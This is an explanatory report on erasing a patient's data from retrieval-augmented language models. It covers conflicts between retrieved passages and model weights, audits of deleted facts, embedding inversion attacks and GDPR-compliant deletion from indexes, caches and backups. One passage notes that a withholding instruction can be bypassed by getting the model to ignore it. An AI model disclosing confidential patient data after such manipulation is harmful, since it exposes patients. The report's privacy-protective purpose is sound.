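Another way to look for knowledge in the weights is to give the model a false passage. The company could supply a note saying that Berg is allergic to latex, then ask the model what she is allergic to. If it still answers "penicillin", the answer probably came from its weights. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between a passage and the weights a context-memory conflict.

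In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied such conflicts in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They identified claims that each model produced consistently across several wordings, then wrote passages that supported each claim, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For the claim that a boulder carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party.

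When the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, which takes no knowledge, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted the knowledge in their weights. When they had to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse if it contradicted that knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with supporting ones.

The models also did worse when told to ignore the passage and use their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Sun and colleagues had already established that the model held these beliefs, but it usually failed to give them when the passage was plausible.

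### What decides whether memory or the passage wins

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, using 9,970 calls. When a single false sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answers before seeing the same sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

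In that second setup, the models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. Each 2.7-fold increase in a subject's Wikipedia page views reduced the odds of following it by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 84.6% of the least popular subjects and 53.8% of the most popular.

The instructions mattered even more. The models followed the document almost every time when told to answer only from it, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. A company looking for leakage should therefore use the second instruction, which is most likely to reveal knowledge held in the weights.

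In September, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reported a larger comparison of 31 models from four families. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. The comparison used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets about five other relations, such as who wrote a book or founded a company.

Larger models tended to favor memory, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorized answers. Other influences were less consistent:

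- In 17 of the 31 models, memory won more often for frequently mentioned countries, but the effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models.
- Training after the initial stage made Qwen3 models give memorized answers 12.7 points less often on average, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 do so 20.9 points more often.
- Changing only the wording of the question shifted the share of memorized answers by up to 95 points in one model.
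- Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the false claim.

How often a fact changes may also matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that passages changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change often, and that this difference predicted the outcome better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity was the better predictor, perhaps because the PopQA questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film. Berg's allergy is a fairly stable fact about an obscure person, so both results suggest that a model would readily follow a false passage about it, even if it had memorized the truth.

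Augenstein also notes that such conflicts are rare in the text real systems retrieve, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a passage. The percentages above come from artificial conflicts and don't measure everyday use.

### Following a passage doesn't show ignorance

A model that follows the false note about latex may not know Berg's real allergy, or it may know the allergy and follow the note anyway. Fouilhé and colleagues told these cases apart by also asking each question without a false statement. When the prompt gave a false author for a book, the smaller Pythia models and all the GPT-2 models almost never named the correct one, but they couldn't name any of the authors without the false statement either. Most models with at least 1.4 billion weights could name a country's capital when asked plainly, so when they repeated a false capital, the false statement had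 overridden something they knew.

The company therefore needs both tests, and should read them together:

| With the datastore off | With a false passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Names penicillin more often than the baselines | Says latex | The weights hold the allergy, but the passage wins |
| Names penicillin more often than the baselines | Says penicillin | The weights hold the allergy and override the passage |
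| Does no better than the baselines | Says latex | The tests have found no sign of the allergy |
| Does no better than the baselines | Says penicillin | The passage may have prompted recall, so the company should try more wordings |

The first row is the dangerous case for a removable system. While the datastore is on, the model appears to take all its answers from the records, and changing a record changes the answer. But once the company deletes Berg's note, the model has no passage to use instead of its weights, and it can still name the allergy from them.

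## Deleting a record and testing whether the fact is gone

After deleting Anna Berg's note, the hospital's company may want to tell her that the note no longer affects any answer. Min and colleagues write that data removed from SILO's datastore is "guaranteed not to contribute to any model predictions", but this is true only under certain conditions. Even then, the system may still be able to state her allergy, because other records can supply the same fact.

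The SILO team tested the effect of removing text from the datastore using the seven Harry Potter books. For each book, they measured SILO's perplexity with a datastore that included the other six, then with one of the same size that included none of the series. Removing the six books made the text harder to predict, raising average perplexity from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 that SILO scored with no datastore.

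However, neither datastore contained the book being tested. If a publisher withdrew one book and left the other six, SILO would still have the datastore that scored 12.9. In one example, SILO predicted the prison name "Azkaban" in the sixth book because it found the name in a similar passage of the fourth.

### When deletion is exact

A deletion is exact if the system afterward behaves like one that never held the record. After the company deletes record r, the probability of answer y to question x is

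$$p(y \mid x;\; \theta, \phi, c, h, D \setminus r)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, φ for the encoder and retriever, c for the index's learned cluster centers and compression patterns (its codebook), h for settings such as λ, and D∖r for the datastore without r. The deletion is exact if θ, φ, c and h would have been the same without r, and if nobody made any remaining record from r. Each condition can fail.

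| Part of the system | How Berg's note could have shaped it | How to avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The company fine-tuned on logged answers that mention her allergy | Leave those logs out of training |
| Encoder and retriever | The company tuned them on questions about her | Tune them on permitted text |
| Index codebook | The software learned it from a sample that included her embeddings | Learn it from permitted text |
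| Settings | The company chose λ by testing on her note | Test on other text |
| Remaining records | A ward summary repeats the allergy | Link each summary to its sources and delete both |

Deleting a record doesn't update the codebook, which is easy to overlook. Min and colleagues learned its 4,096 cluster centers from a sample of one million embeddings, and each center is the average of the sampled embeddings in its cluster. Suppose a cluster has three sampled embeddings, at (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3), and the first comes from Berg's note. The center is at (0.8, 0.2). It stays there after her record is deleted, although it would be at (0.75, 0.25) if her note had never been in the sample. A search looks only in the clusters with the nearest centers, so a misplaced center can change which records the search finds.

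This could happen often, but the effect would be small. SILO's datastore of clinical notes held about 520 million records. If the software drew its million embeddings at random from a datastore that size, a note of 300 records would have a 44% chance of contributing at least one. But each cluster would average 244 sampled embeddings, so removing one would typically move the center by only about 0.4% of the distance between the center and that embedding. A company that wants an exact deletion can rebuild the index without the note. If the datastore is small, the company can compare each query with every record without using cluster centers.

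Settings chosen using a set of data can also remain in place after some of that data is deleted. Suppose a company chooses λ by testing on its clinical notes, and thousands of patients then withdraw theirs. The company might have chosen a lower value if it had started with only the remaining notes.

Some of these failures matter much more than others. Anyone who reads the ward summary can learn that Berg is allergic to penicillin, but nobody could learn it from a slightly misplaced cluster center or an outdated λ. A company could reasonably leave small traces in the index until its next scheduled rebuild, as long as it doesn't call the deletion exact before then.

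### An audit of 12,228 deletions

To measure how often a fact survives the deletion of its record, Raeesi and Roed audited the first LMLM. They used the released version with 382 million weights and asked each question under three conditions:

- The database is intact and retrieval is on.
- The fact is deleted and retrieval is on.
- The fact is deleted and retrieval is off.

They defined two quantities for each deleted fact f with answer o:

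$$L(f) = \mathbb{1}[Y_{\text{off}} = o], \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{1}[Y_{\text{on}} = o \ \text{and}\ Y_{\text{off}} \neq o]$$

$Y_{\text{on}}$ and $Y_{\text{off}}$ are the model's answers after the deletion, with retrieval on and off. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The average of L is parametric leakage, the share of deleted answers that the weights can supply. The average of R is retrieval-mediated correctness, the share that the model gives only with help from the remaining records. Their sum is the total share of deleted answers that the model can still give.

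The audit covered 13 databases. One came from the released LMLM database, and the researchers built the other 12 by applying four designs to facts about countries, politicians and sports. The simplest design stored each fact once. Another stored facts under aliases, such as "POTUS" for the US president. A third added similar facts with different answers, such as the largest city in the United States alongside its capital. The last added decoys with the same answer, such as a record giving Washington, D.C. as the "Seat of Government" of the "Government of United States".

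To delete a fact, the researchers removed every record whose entity, relation and value all matched it, including known aliases. They then checked that no match remained. The decoys stayed in the datastore because their entities and relations were worded differently.

The experiment used six prompts for each fact: a direct question, a rewording of it, a question with some context, a sentence to complete, a short text to continue, and a question preceded by worked examples. With 2,038 facts, there were 12,228 trials. The table gives counts per 1,000 trials, and the "before" figures are approximate.

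| Database | Correct before deletion | Surviving after deletion | Survivors relative to correct answers before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released LMLM database | 460 | 7 | 2% |
| Each fact stored once | 330 | 37 | 11% |
| Facts stored under aliases | 330 | 62 | 19% |
| Similar facts with different answers | 460 | 72 | 16% |
| Decoys with the same answer | 330 | 136 | 41% |

The weights supplied the answer in 0.11% of trials. In nearly all the other trials where the fact survived deletion, the answer depended on retrieval. The last column matters because the model often failed even with the database intact, and a fact it couldn't state before deletion can't count as surviving it.

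Results also varied widely among the decoy databases, which the average doesn't show. With the decoy database about politicians, the model answered almost nothing correctly even before the deletions. Excluding that database raises the survival rate for decoys from 136 to about 207 per 1,000. For direct questions about countries, a word-overlap score fell only from 63% to 47% after the deletions.

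A hospital's datastore may well resemble the decoy databases. Berg's allergy could appear in her admission form, a pharmacy warning and her discharge letter, worded differently each time. Deleting only the records that match the original note would leave the other copies in place.

### Why answers survived, and why some became wrong

Some answers stayed the same after deletion even where the database had stored each fact only once. One likely reason is that the audit's software returned the most similar record even when no record passed the similarity threshold. If the researchers deleted the record of one politician's party, the search might return the record of a colleague in the same party.

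Returning the nearest record can also produce a wrong answer. In one example, after the researchers deleted the capital of the United States, the model retrieved the country's largest city and answered "New York City". This kind of error would be dangerous in a hospital. If the company deleted Berg's allergy and the search returned another patient's latex allergy, a doctor might read that Berg is allergic to latex. The company should make the system return "unknown" when no record matches closely. After a deletion, it should check for new errors as well as for surviving facts.

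Raeesi and Roed call a surviving answer a retrieval artifact if none of the retrieved records is equivalent to the deleted one. They found that the rate of artifacts almost exactly matched the rate of retrieval-mediated correctness, and they prove that the two must match whenever the deletion is complete and the weights don't supply the answer. The match therefore confirms that their deletion procedure worked, but it doesn't explain how each answer survived. "Artifact" is misleading in some cases, since a record giving Washington as the seat of government states the deleted fact in other words.

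The wording of the question mattered less than the contents of the database. The survival rate of deleted facts ranged from 6.1% for sentence completion to 9.9% for direct questions.

The researchers suggest two ways to make a fact less likely to survive deletion. An operator could delete every record whose embedding is close to the deleted one, or store each fact once and have its aliases point to that record. Deleting by similarity is risky in a hospital, because the records closest to Berg's penicillin allergy may include other patients' penicillin allergies. Using pointers is safer, but only if staff recognize when differently worded records state the same fact.

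The audit tested one small model with short English facts, and its custom databases held only 100 to 240 facts each. The result for the released database comes from 100 of its 54.6 million facts, and the researchers leave a full audit for future work.

### The TOFU benchmark

TOFU, released in 2024, is a standard test of whether a model has forgotten something. It contains 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. In the version used for LMLMs, the system must forget 5% of this material, or ten authors and 200 questions. It is then compared with a retain model, which is trained only on the other 95%.

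TOFU reports two main results, forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test that compares the two models' outputs on the forgotten questions. Model utility combines three measures of answer quality on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. The system should match the retain model on the forgotten questions, so scoring very low on those questions isn't necessarily good.

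Zhao and colleagues applied the LMLM method to a Llama model with one billion weights. They fine-tuned it on all 200 authors, masking the loss on the facts in the database, then deleted the records for the authors it had to forget. The p-value was above 0.05 and utility didn't fall. Feldman and colleagues got the same result with Co-LMLM. Both teams compared their systems with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely, and both found that NPO reduced utility.

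These results are encouraging because both models had trained on text about the forgotten authors, so the tests covered masking as well as deletion. But some scores depend on the probabilities the models gave to reference answers, and both teams masked parts of those answers when scoring their own systems. Zhao and colleagues warn that their probability-based scores therefore aren't directly comparable with other methods' scores.

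TOFU is also an easy test for a datastore. The authors it describes are fictional, so no public report repeats their details. All the facts about each forgotten author are deleted together, so few related facts remain from which to infer them. If Berg asked the company to erase only her allergy and keep the rest of her medical history, the remaining records could hold many more clues to the allergy.

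### Why a high p-value doesn't show that two models are equal

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models behaved alike. A value above 0.05 means the test didn't detect a difference. The models may be very similar, or the test may have been too small.

Suppose a retain model answers 2 of 20 questions correctly (10%) and the system with deleted records answers 6 (30%). An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24. With the same percentages on 200 questions, the p-value would be far below 0.001.

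In the audit's 600 trials on the released database, for example, four deleted answers survived with retrieval on but not with it off, and none survived only with it off. Retrieval had restored those four answers, but the p-value was 0.125, which Raeesi and Roed attribute to too little data.

To show that two systems perform similarly, a company should decide in advance how large a difference it would accept, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. If both systems answer about 10% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus six percentage points. Narrowing it to plus or minus two points would take about 1,700 questions per system, assuming the questions are independent.

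### Facts that can be inferred

The model may also be able to infer a deleted fact from the remaining records. Suppose the company deletes every mention of Berg's allergy but keeps a record that she received clindamycin for a throat infection. If a treatment guideline in the datastore reserves clindamycin for patients allergic to penicillin, the model could infer that Berg is probably allergic to it.

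Researchers have studied this problem mainly in model weights. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano but can still infer it from the facts that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters.

To test whether a fact is gone, Wei and colleagues start with its subject and query the model about related facts, using a public knowledge graph such as Wikidata to suggest candidates. They keep the facts the model confirms with enough confidence, follow their connections for a few steps, and use a strong language model to judge whether someone could infer the deleted fact from the results. They found that ordinary tests overestimate how much knowledge has been removed from a model, and that even related facts the model confirms with low confidence can reveal the deleted one.

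The hospital's company could run the same test with retrieval on, so that the collection includes facts from both the datastore and the weights. An inference may need one fact from each. The company can delete the clindamycin record, but if it trained the model on medical textbooks, the treatment guideline is also in the weights.

Deleting every related fact would do unnecessary damage, so Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for the smallest set of facts whose removal breaks every chain of inference. They define a chain's strength as the model's confidence in its least certain fact, so a chain of two facts with confidence 0.9 and 0.3 has a strength of 0.3. They then find the set with the lowest total confidence that includes at least one fact from every chain, known as a minimum cut.

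In a datastore, the company could instead base the cost on how many other answers need a record. Suppose two chains lead to Berg's allergy:

| Chain | Record about Berg | Cost | General record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | She received clindamycin | 1 | The treatment guideline | 40 |
| Bracelet | She wears a red bracelet | 1 | Red bracelets warn of penicillin allergy | 25 |

The cut with the lowest penalty removes the two records about Berg, for a penalty of 2. Deleting all four records would raise the penalty to 67 and make the system worse for other patients. If the hospital needs to keep her prescription history, though, it can remove the explicit statement of the allergy but can't promise that nobody could infer it.

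The search for chains may also miss some. Wang and colleagues found more chains by decoding signals from a model's middle layers than they could from its answers alone. They tested two models, with 27 and 31 billion weights, so larger models may be able to reconstruct facts through connections a reviewer wouldn't notice.

ERASE is a method for keeping retrieval systems up to date. It looks for older records that each new document affects and deletes or rewrites them. If a new test showed that Berg was no longer allergic to penicillin, this kind of system could also correct her ward summary. A deletion request requires a similar search for related records, but it provides no new fact to replace them.

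### Withholding a fact doesn't remove it

Retrieval can also make a model withhold a fact that is still in its weights. The company could add a record saying that Berg's allergies are confidential and that the assistant must not discuss them. When someone asks about her, the search puts this instruction in the prompt, and the model declines to answer.

This may be useful as a temporary measure, but it doesn't remove the fact. The model can still reveal the allergy if the search doesn't retrieve the instruction, someone gets the model to ignore it, or the operator turns retrieval off. Testing with retrieval both on and off would show the difference between withholding a fact and removing it, because a withheld fact can return when retrieval is off.

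### A procedure for testing a deletion

The company can combine these methods in a test that it plans before deleting anything:

1. Find the records to delete. Search by document identifier, by Berg's name and its variants, and by embedding similarity. Have a reviewer look for paraphrases and for facts that imply the allergy.
2. Ask about the allergy in several ways with the datastore intact. Save each answer and its retrieval trace, the list of records the search returned. If the model can't state the fact now, its failure to do so later proves nothing.
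3. Delete the records and everything derived from them.
4. Ask the same questions with retrieval on, then with retrieval off.
5. Ask matching questions about invented patients to measure how often the model guesses "penicillin".
6. Inspect the retrieval traces for any answers that survive.

The results need to be read together:

| Retrieval on | Retrieval off | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
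| Correct | Wrong | A remaining record states or implies the fact | Find it in the trace, delete it and test again |
| Correct | Correct | The weights supply the fact, or the model guessed | Compare with the invented patients |
| Wrong | Correct | The weights may hold the fact while a retrieved record hides it | Treat it as possible leakage |
| Wrong | Wrong | The test found no sign of the fact | Check that the test was large enough |

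The traces are especially important for Co-LMLM, which answers from its weights when no record matches closely enough. A correct answer with retrieval on could come from a record or from the weights. With RAG, the company can remove the retrieved passages one at a time and see when the answer disappears. If two passages both state the allergy, it has to remove them together.

The size of the test determines how strong a claim the company can make. If each deletion fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on q:

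$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 deletions fail. To claim fewer than one in 1,000 at the same confidence level, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials must be independent, so rewordings of one question should not count as separate trials. In the audit, the model produced no deleted answers from its weights in 600 trials on the released database. Those trials covered only 100 facts, each tested six ways, so 3% is a safer upper limit on the rate than the 0.5% that 600 independent trials would give.

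The company can test its deletion process on many planted records about invented patients, with aliases, summaries and paraphrases like those in the real datastore, because it can't run thousands of independent trials on Berg's allergy alone. For Berg's own record, it can ask each question repeatedly with the model's usual randomness. If none of 300 answers to one question reveals the allergy, the chance of disclosure is probably below 1% per attempt. That may still be too high, since someone who asked 100 times at a 1% risk would have a 63% chance of getting the answer at least once.

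## Erasing the copies in indexes, caches and backups

Suppose the company has deleted Anna Berg's note and finds no sign of her allergy when it tests the assistant's answers. The note may still be on disk, because many databases use soft deletion, which marks a record as deleted and hides it from searches but leaves its data in place. Someone who obtained the server's files or an old backup could read the note without using the assistant.

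### What European law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people have their personal data erased "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies, such as withdrawn consent. There are five exemptions, including those for legal duties to keep data and some public health purposes. A hospital may therefore have to keep Berg's note in its medical records, but that wouldn't automatically justify keeping copies in an AI assistant.

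*Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law doesn't define erasure. Organizations therefore have to learn from enforcement how far a deletion must go. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) examined 205 decisions from the GDPR's first five years that cite Article 17. In one case close to soft deletion, the French regulator fined the retailer Brico Privé €500,000 because it deactivated customers' accounts but kept their data. In 17 other cases, organizations told people that their data was gone but had done nothing to delete it.

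The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) applies the GDPR to retrieval systems. In it, Germany's data protection authorities conclude that people's rights cover prompts, answers, source documents and the vector database, which stores the embeddings. Operators can usually honor erasure requests there, because they can find and delete individual entries. The authorities consider the problem of honoring the same rights in language models themselves largely unsolved.

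They also discuss Opinion 28/2024 on AI models from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities. Adding a datastore doesn't make an unlawfully trained model lawful, but it may count under the opinion as a measure that reduces the risk to people. Such measures must go beyond what the law already requires, so the company probably couldn't count erasing Berg's note when she was entitled to the erasure anyway.

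### Where the copies are

The company has to trace the note through every part of the system that stored it or something made from it.

| Copy | What the company should do | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | Delete it, or move it out of the assistant's reach if the hospital must keep it | The next import doesn't bring the note back |
| Passages | Delete every passage with the note's identifier, then compact the database files | A search of the raw files finds no phrase from the note |
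| Embeddings and index | Rebuild the index from the remaining records and delete the old files | The new index holds only identifiers of live records |
| Replicas on other servers | Install the new index on each one | Every server runs the same index version |
| Caches | Clear them or let them expire | The oldest entry is newer than the deletion |
| Conversation logs | Delete conversations that used the note | A search for the record's identifier finds none |
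| Summaries | Delete or rewrite them | Every remaining summary links only to live records |
| Backups | Rewrite them, let them expire or destroy their encryption key | A test restore doesn't recover the note |
| Outside providers | Send them the deletion request | They confirm which copies they deleted and when |

Two kinds of cache need checking, because both can still contain information from Berg's note after it is deleted from the datastore. A retrieval cache stores recent search results or answers, and a prompt cache stores the model's internal signals for text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to process the text again.

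Sun and colleagues show that deletion in Elasticsearch, a popular search engine, works differently depending on where the data is stored. The delete command only marks a document as deleted. The text stays in the main files until the software merges them, and in a log of recent changes until the software writes those changes to the main files. It can stay in backups and event logs indefinitely. The software can't remove one person's data from a cache, so the operator has to clear the whole cache.

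Sun and colleagues wrote a script to erase all these copies and tested it on 36 million documents (33 gigabytes). Clearing the caches took about ten milliseconds but cut the search engine's speed to 50–60% of normal, and it took six to eight seconds to recover. Backups took the longest because the operator had to restore each one, delete the data and save a new copy. Restoring and saving each took about 12 minutes. Merging the main files took under a millisecond, which seems too fast for the software to have rewritten much of them, so a company using this method should search the files afterward to check that the data is gone.

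Logs need particular care, because the company's deletion test creates new copies. The answers the company saved before deleting the note state Berg's allergy, so it should delete them once the test is over. It also needs a list of completed deletions, so that it can repeat them if it restores an old backup. That list should contain record identifiers and dates, not the deleted text. The Belgian regulator reprimanded an organization in 2022 for logging too much about erasure requests.

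Summaries pose a different problem, because they can contain traces of a deletion. Mehrotra, Naumann and colleagues (2026) warn that someone may infer the deleted value from such traces. If Berg's ward summary reads "Drug allergy: removed at patient's request", a reader can still tell that she has a drug allergy.

### Why a graph index keeps deleted records

Embeddings are harder to delete than text because a search may pass through one record's embedding to reach another. Many vector databases use an index called HNSW, which Malkov and Yashunin introduced in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs* (2016). The index is a network in which each record is a node linked to similar records.

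The network has several layers. The bottom one contains every record, and each layer above contains a smaller selection, so its links cover longer distances. A search starts at the top and keeps moving to the linked record nearest the query. When it can't get any nearer, it drops down a layer and continues. In the bottom layer, it returns the nearest records it finds.

Suppose the bottom layer has five records whose embeddings are the single numbers 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8. Each record links only to the records on either side, and Berg's note is at 5. A search for 8 that starts at 1 passes through 3, 5 and 6. If the company removes Berg's node and its links, the search stops at 3. The records at 6 and 8 still exist, but the search can't reach them.

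If the company only marks Berg's node as deleted, the search can still pass through it and leave it out of the results. Real indexes have more links, often 16 or 32 per record, so removing one node rarely does this much damage, but the damage can build up. In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) studied a common HNSW program that can give a deleted record's place to a new one and then repair the nearby links. After they deleted and reinserted 5% of the records about 3,000 times, searches could no longer reach 3% to 4% of the records.

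*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compares marking nodes as deleted, removing them without repairing links, and rebuilding the index. It tests these methods on indexes of 500,000 records, replacing some of the records in each round.

| Method | Speed | Search accuracy after repeated rounds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the nodes | About 0.0001 seconds for 100,000 records | Lowest, and keeps falling | Grows every round |
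| Remove the nodes | Up to 100 seconds for 100,000 records | Slightly below rebuilding, then levels off | Stays constant |
| Rebuild the index | About as long for 1,000 records as for 100,000 | Highest | Stays constant |

It therefore makes sense to handle many requests in one rebuild rather than rebuild after each one. The company could also keep a separate index for each hospital department and rebuild only the one that held Berg's note.

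Until then, the system continues to use her embedding. Culatana and Li (2026), in *Beyond Output Filtering*, tested Faiss, a widely used search library, on an index of 114,516 embeddings after deleting 70% of them. Faiss never returned a deleted record, but its built-in filter didn't reduce the number of distances it calculated. All 100 replayed searches compared the query with at least one deleted embedding. In Faiss, only a rebuild stopped this. Culatana and Li also wrote a search method that checks whether a record is live before using its embedding, and repairs the links between live records.

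The repairs made no difference to accuracy when the deleted records were scattered at random. When the deleted records were similar to one another, as one patient's might be, the new method found 16 percentage points more of the correct neighbors than the Faiss filter at a 70% deletion rate. A full rebuild was even more accurate. Culatana and Li stress that users can't see these comparisons, so they are a compliance problem rather than a way for users to extract data.

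Checking search results can't show whether copies of a deleted record remain in indexes, caches or backups. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records using the ordinary commands of five vector databases and search tools, and the records disappeared from the results in all 270 trials. They also argue that a deleted record continues to influence searches, because the results changed more when they deleted the top result than when they deleted a similar record further down. This is weak evidence, since removing the top result always changes the list. The effect remained after they rebuilt the index, as one would expect if the record's absence caused it.

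### Recovering text from deleted embeddings

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested whether soft-deleted embeddings remain in the files of three systems that use HNSW: ChromaDB, Faiss and Weaviate. They stored 5,000 Wikipedia articles in each and deleted 500. The deleted articles no longer appeared in ChromaDB's search results, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings, almost unchanged, from its index file. They also recovered the embeddings from Faiss, though the type of Faiss index they used has no delete function. They couldn't read Weaviate's files, but its disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletions, so they inferred that it had kept the data. Only the ChromaDB test therefore showed directly that data remained after a deletion command.

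The researchers then used an inversion model, which tries to reconstruct text from its embedding. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order and equals 1 for identical texts. The Wikipedia reconstructions averaged 0.207, so most of the wording was wrong. But the model still recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places from 98 biographies of living people.

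It did better on 1,000 invented clinical records:

| Detail | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Gender | 73.4% |
| First name | 65.0% |
| Surname | 49.9% |
| Diagnosis | 28.0% |
| Drug | 3.4% |
| Date of birth | 0% |

Guessing would get gender right about half the time, but it doesn't explain the surnames. When Chakraborttii and colleagues gave the model 200 random embeddings, it never produced a correct surname.

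Real clinical notes were much harder, with scores below 0.01 on 100 intensive-care records. Further training on medical text and a more thorough search for likely wordings raised the score to 0.232 on the records the researchers retained. An attacker with this model would probably learn less from Berg's embedding than the clinical table suggests, but a backup could last long enough for someone to try a better model.

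Compressing the embeddings gives limited protection. Product quantization, the method many kNN-LMs use to save space, preserved 78% of the reconstruction score. Adding random noise wasn't practical, because the smallest amount tested cut the score to 0.083 but left searches finding only 55.8% of the correct neighbors.

Short texts are easier to reconstruct exactly. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested current commercial embedding models on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, they exactly reconstructed 47.4% of health-related requests from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from those made by Mistral's mistral-embed. The requests were often formulaic, such as questions about the symptoms of a disease, so the rates may not apply to clinical notes. They also cite a 2023 experiment that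 recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

An embedding of Berg's note is therefore not anonymous, even though nobody can read it directly. It is designed to preserve the note's meaning, and the database usually links it to a document identifier. Someone with the same embedding model could also guess the allergy without reconstructing the text, by embedding "Anna Berg is allergic to penicillin" and the same sentence with other drugs, then checking which is closest to the stored embedding. The company should treat embeddings as personal data and erase them along with the text.

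### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy reaches every copy.

| Remedy | Cost | What it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled rebuild | A full rebuild each time, however few records have gone | The live index | Backups and other copies of the old index |
| Secure overwrite | Low for one file | The file that the company overwrites | Read-only backups and old blocks on solid-state drives |
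| One encryption key per patient | Managing many keys, then milliseconds per deletion | Every encrypted copy, including backups | Unencrypted copies in memory, caches and logs |
| Short cache retention | More repeated searches and slower answers | Caches that staff forget to clear | Everything outside the caches |

Secure overwriting replaces the stored bytes with zeros or random values. It is less reliable on solid-state drives, which often write new data to a different place and don't erase the old data until later. Overwriting an embedding inside an HNSW index also disrupts searches that pass through it.

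If the company encrypts data, it can later make the encrypted copies unreadable by destroying the key, even if it can't find them all. Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted 500 deleted embeddings and discarded the key in 2.5 milliseconds, while rebuilding the index took 2.25 seconds. The inversion model recovered nothing afterward. But the encrypted embeddings stayed in the index as meaningless points, and searches found 90.4% of the correct neighbors, down from 100%. The company would still need to rebuild the index eventually.

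Their comparison makes rebuilding the index look worse than it is. They count rebuilding as a failure because an attacker might have copied the old index first, but their own method has the same weakness. It encrypts the embeddings only at deletion, so backups made before then still contain readable copies.

The company would have to encrypt Berg's note and embeddings before first writing them to disk, so that destroying her key would make even old backups of her data unreadable. The system can only search unencrypted embeddings, so it would decrypt them in memory and keep them there until the next rebuild. A ward summary that covers several patients would need a separately encrypted entry for each patient.

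The key also needs to be stored securely, apart from the data. If the company backs them up together, anyone who restores the backup can use the key to read the data. Deleting the key from an ordinary database may not erase it, because databases often leave deleted values on disk. A dedicated key-management device or service avoids this problem if it also destroys its own backups of the key.

Culatana and Li propose proving deletion with certificates that list which embeddings a sample of searches used, so an auditor can check that none belonged to deleted records. They acknowledge that these certificates can expose mistakes by an honest operator but can't stop a dishonest one from forging them. Chakraborttii and colleagues also propose a certificate, but theirs is a signed statement that the operator replaced a key at a certain time. An auditor can verify who signed it, but not that every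 copy of the old key is gone.

### Working to a deadline

The time needed to erase the last copy is

$$T = t_{\text{review}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{build}} + t_{\text{backup}}$$

where the terms are the time to approve the request, the longest wait for the next rebuild, the time to build and install the new index, and how long the company keeps backups. The backup period comes last because the company may back up the old index just before replacing it.

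Suppose the company wants to erase everything within 30 days. It approves requests within three days, rebuilds weekly, needs one day to install the new index and keeps backups for 14 days. If Berg writes on March 1, this is the slowest schedule:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 4 | The company approves the request, hides the note, clears the caches and deletes the relevant logs |
| March 11 | The weekly rebuild starts |
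| March 12 | The new index replaces the old one on every server |
| March 26 | The last backup containing the old index expires |

The total is 3 + 7 + 1 + 14 = 25 days. If the company kept backups for 35 days, the last copy would survive until April 16, 46 days after the request. Rebuilding every day would reduce this only to 40 days and require seven times as many rebuilds. The company would do better to shorten its backup period or encrypt each patient's data with a separate key. If it destroyed Berg's key on March 4, her data in the backups would become unreadable that day, and the last unencrypted embedding would leave the servers' memory on March 12.

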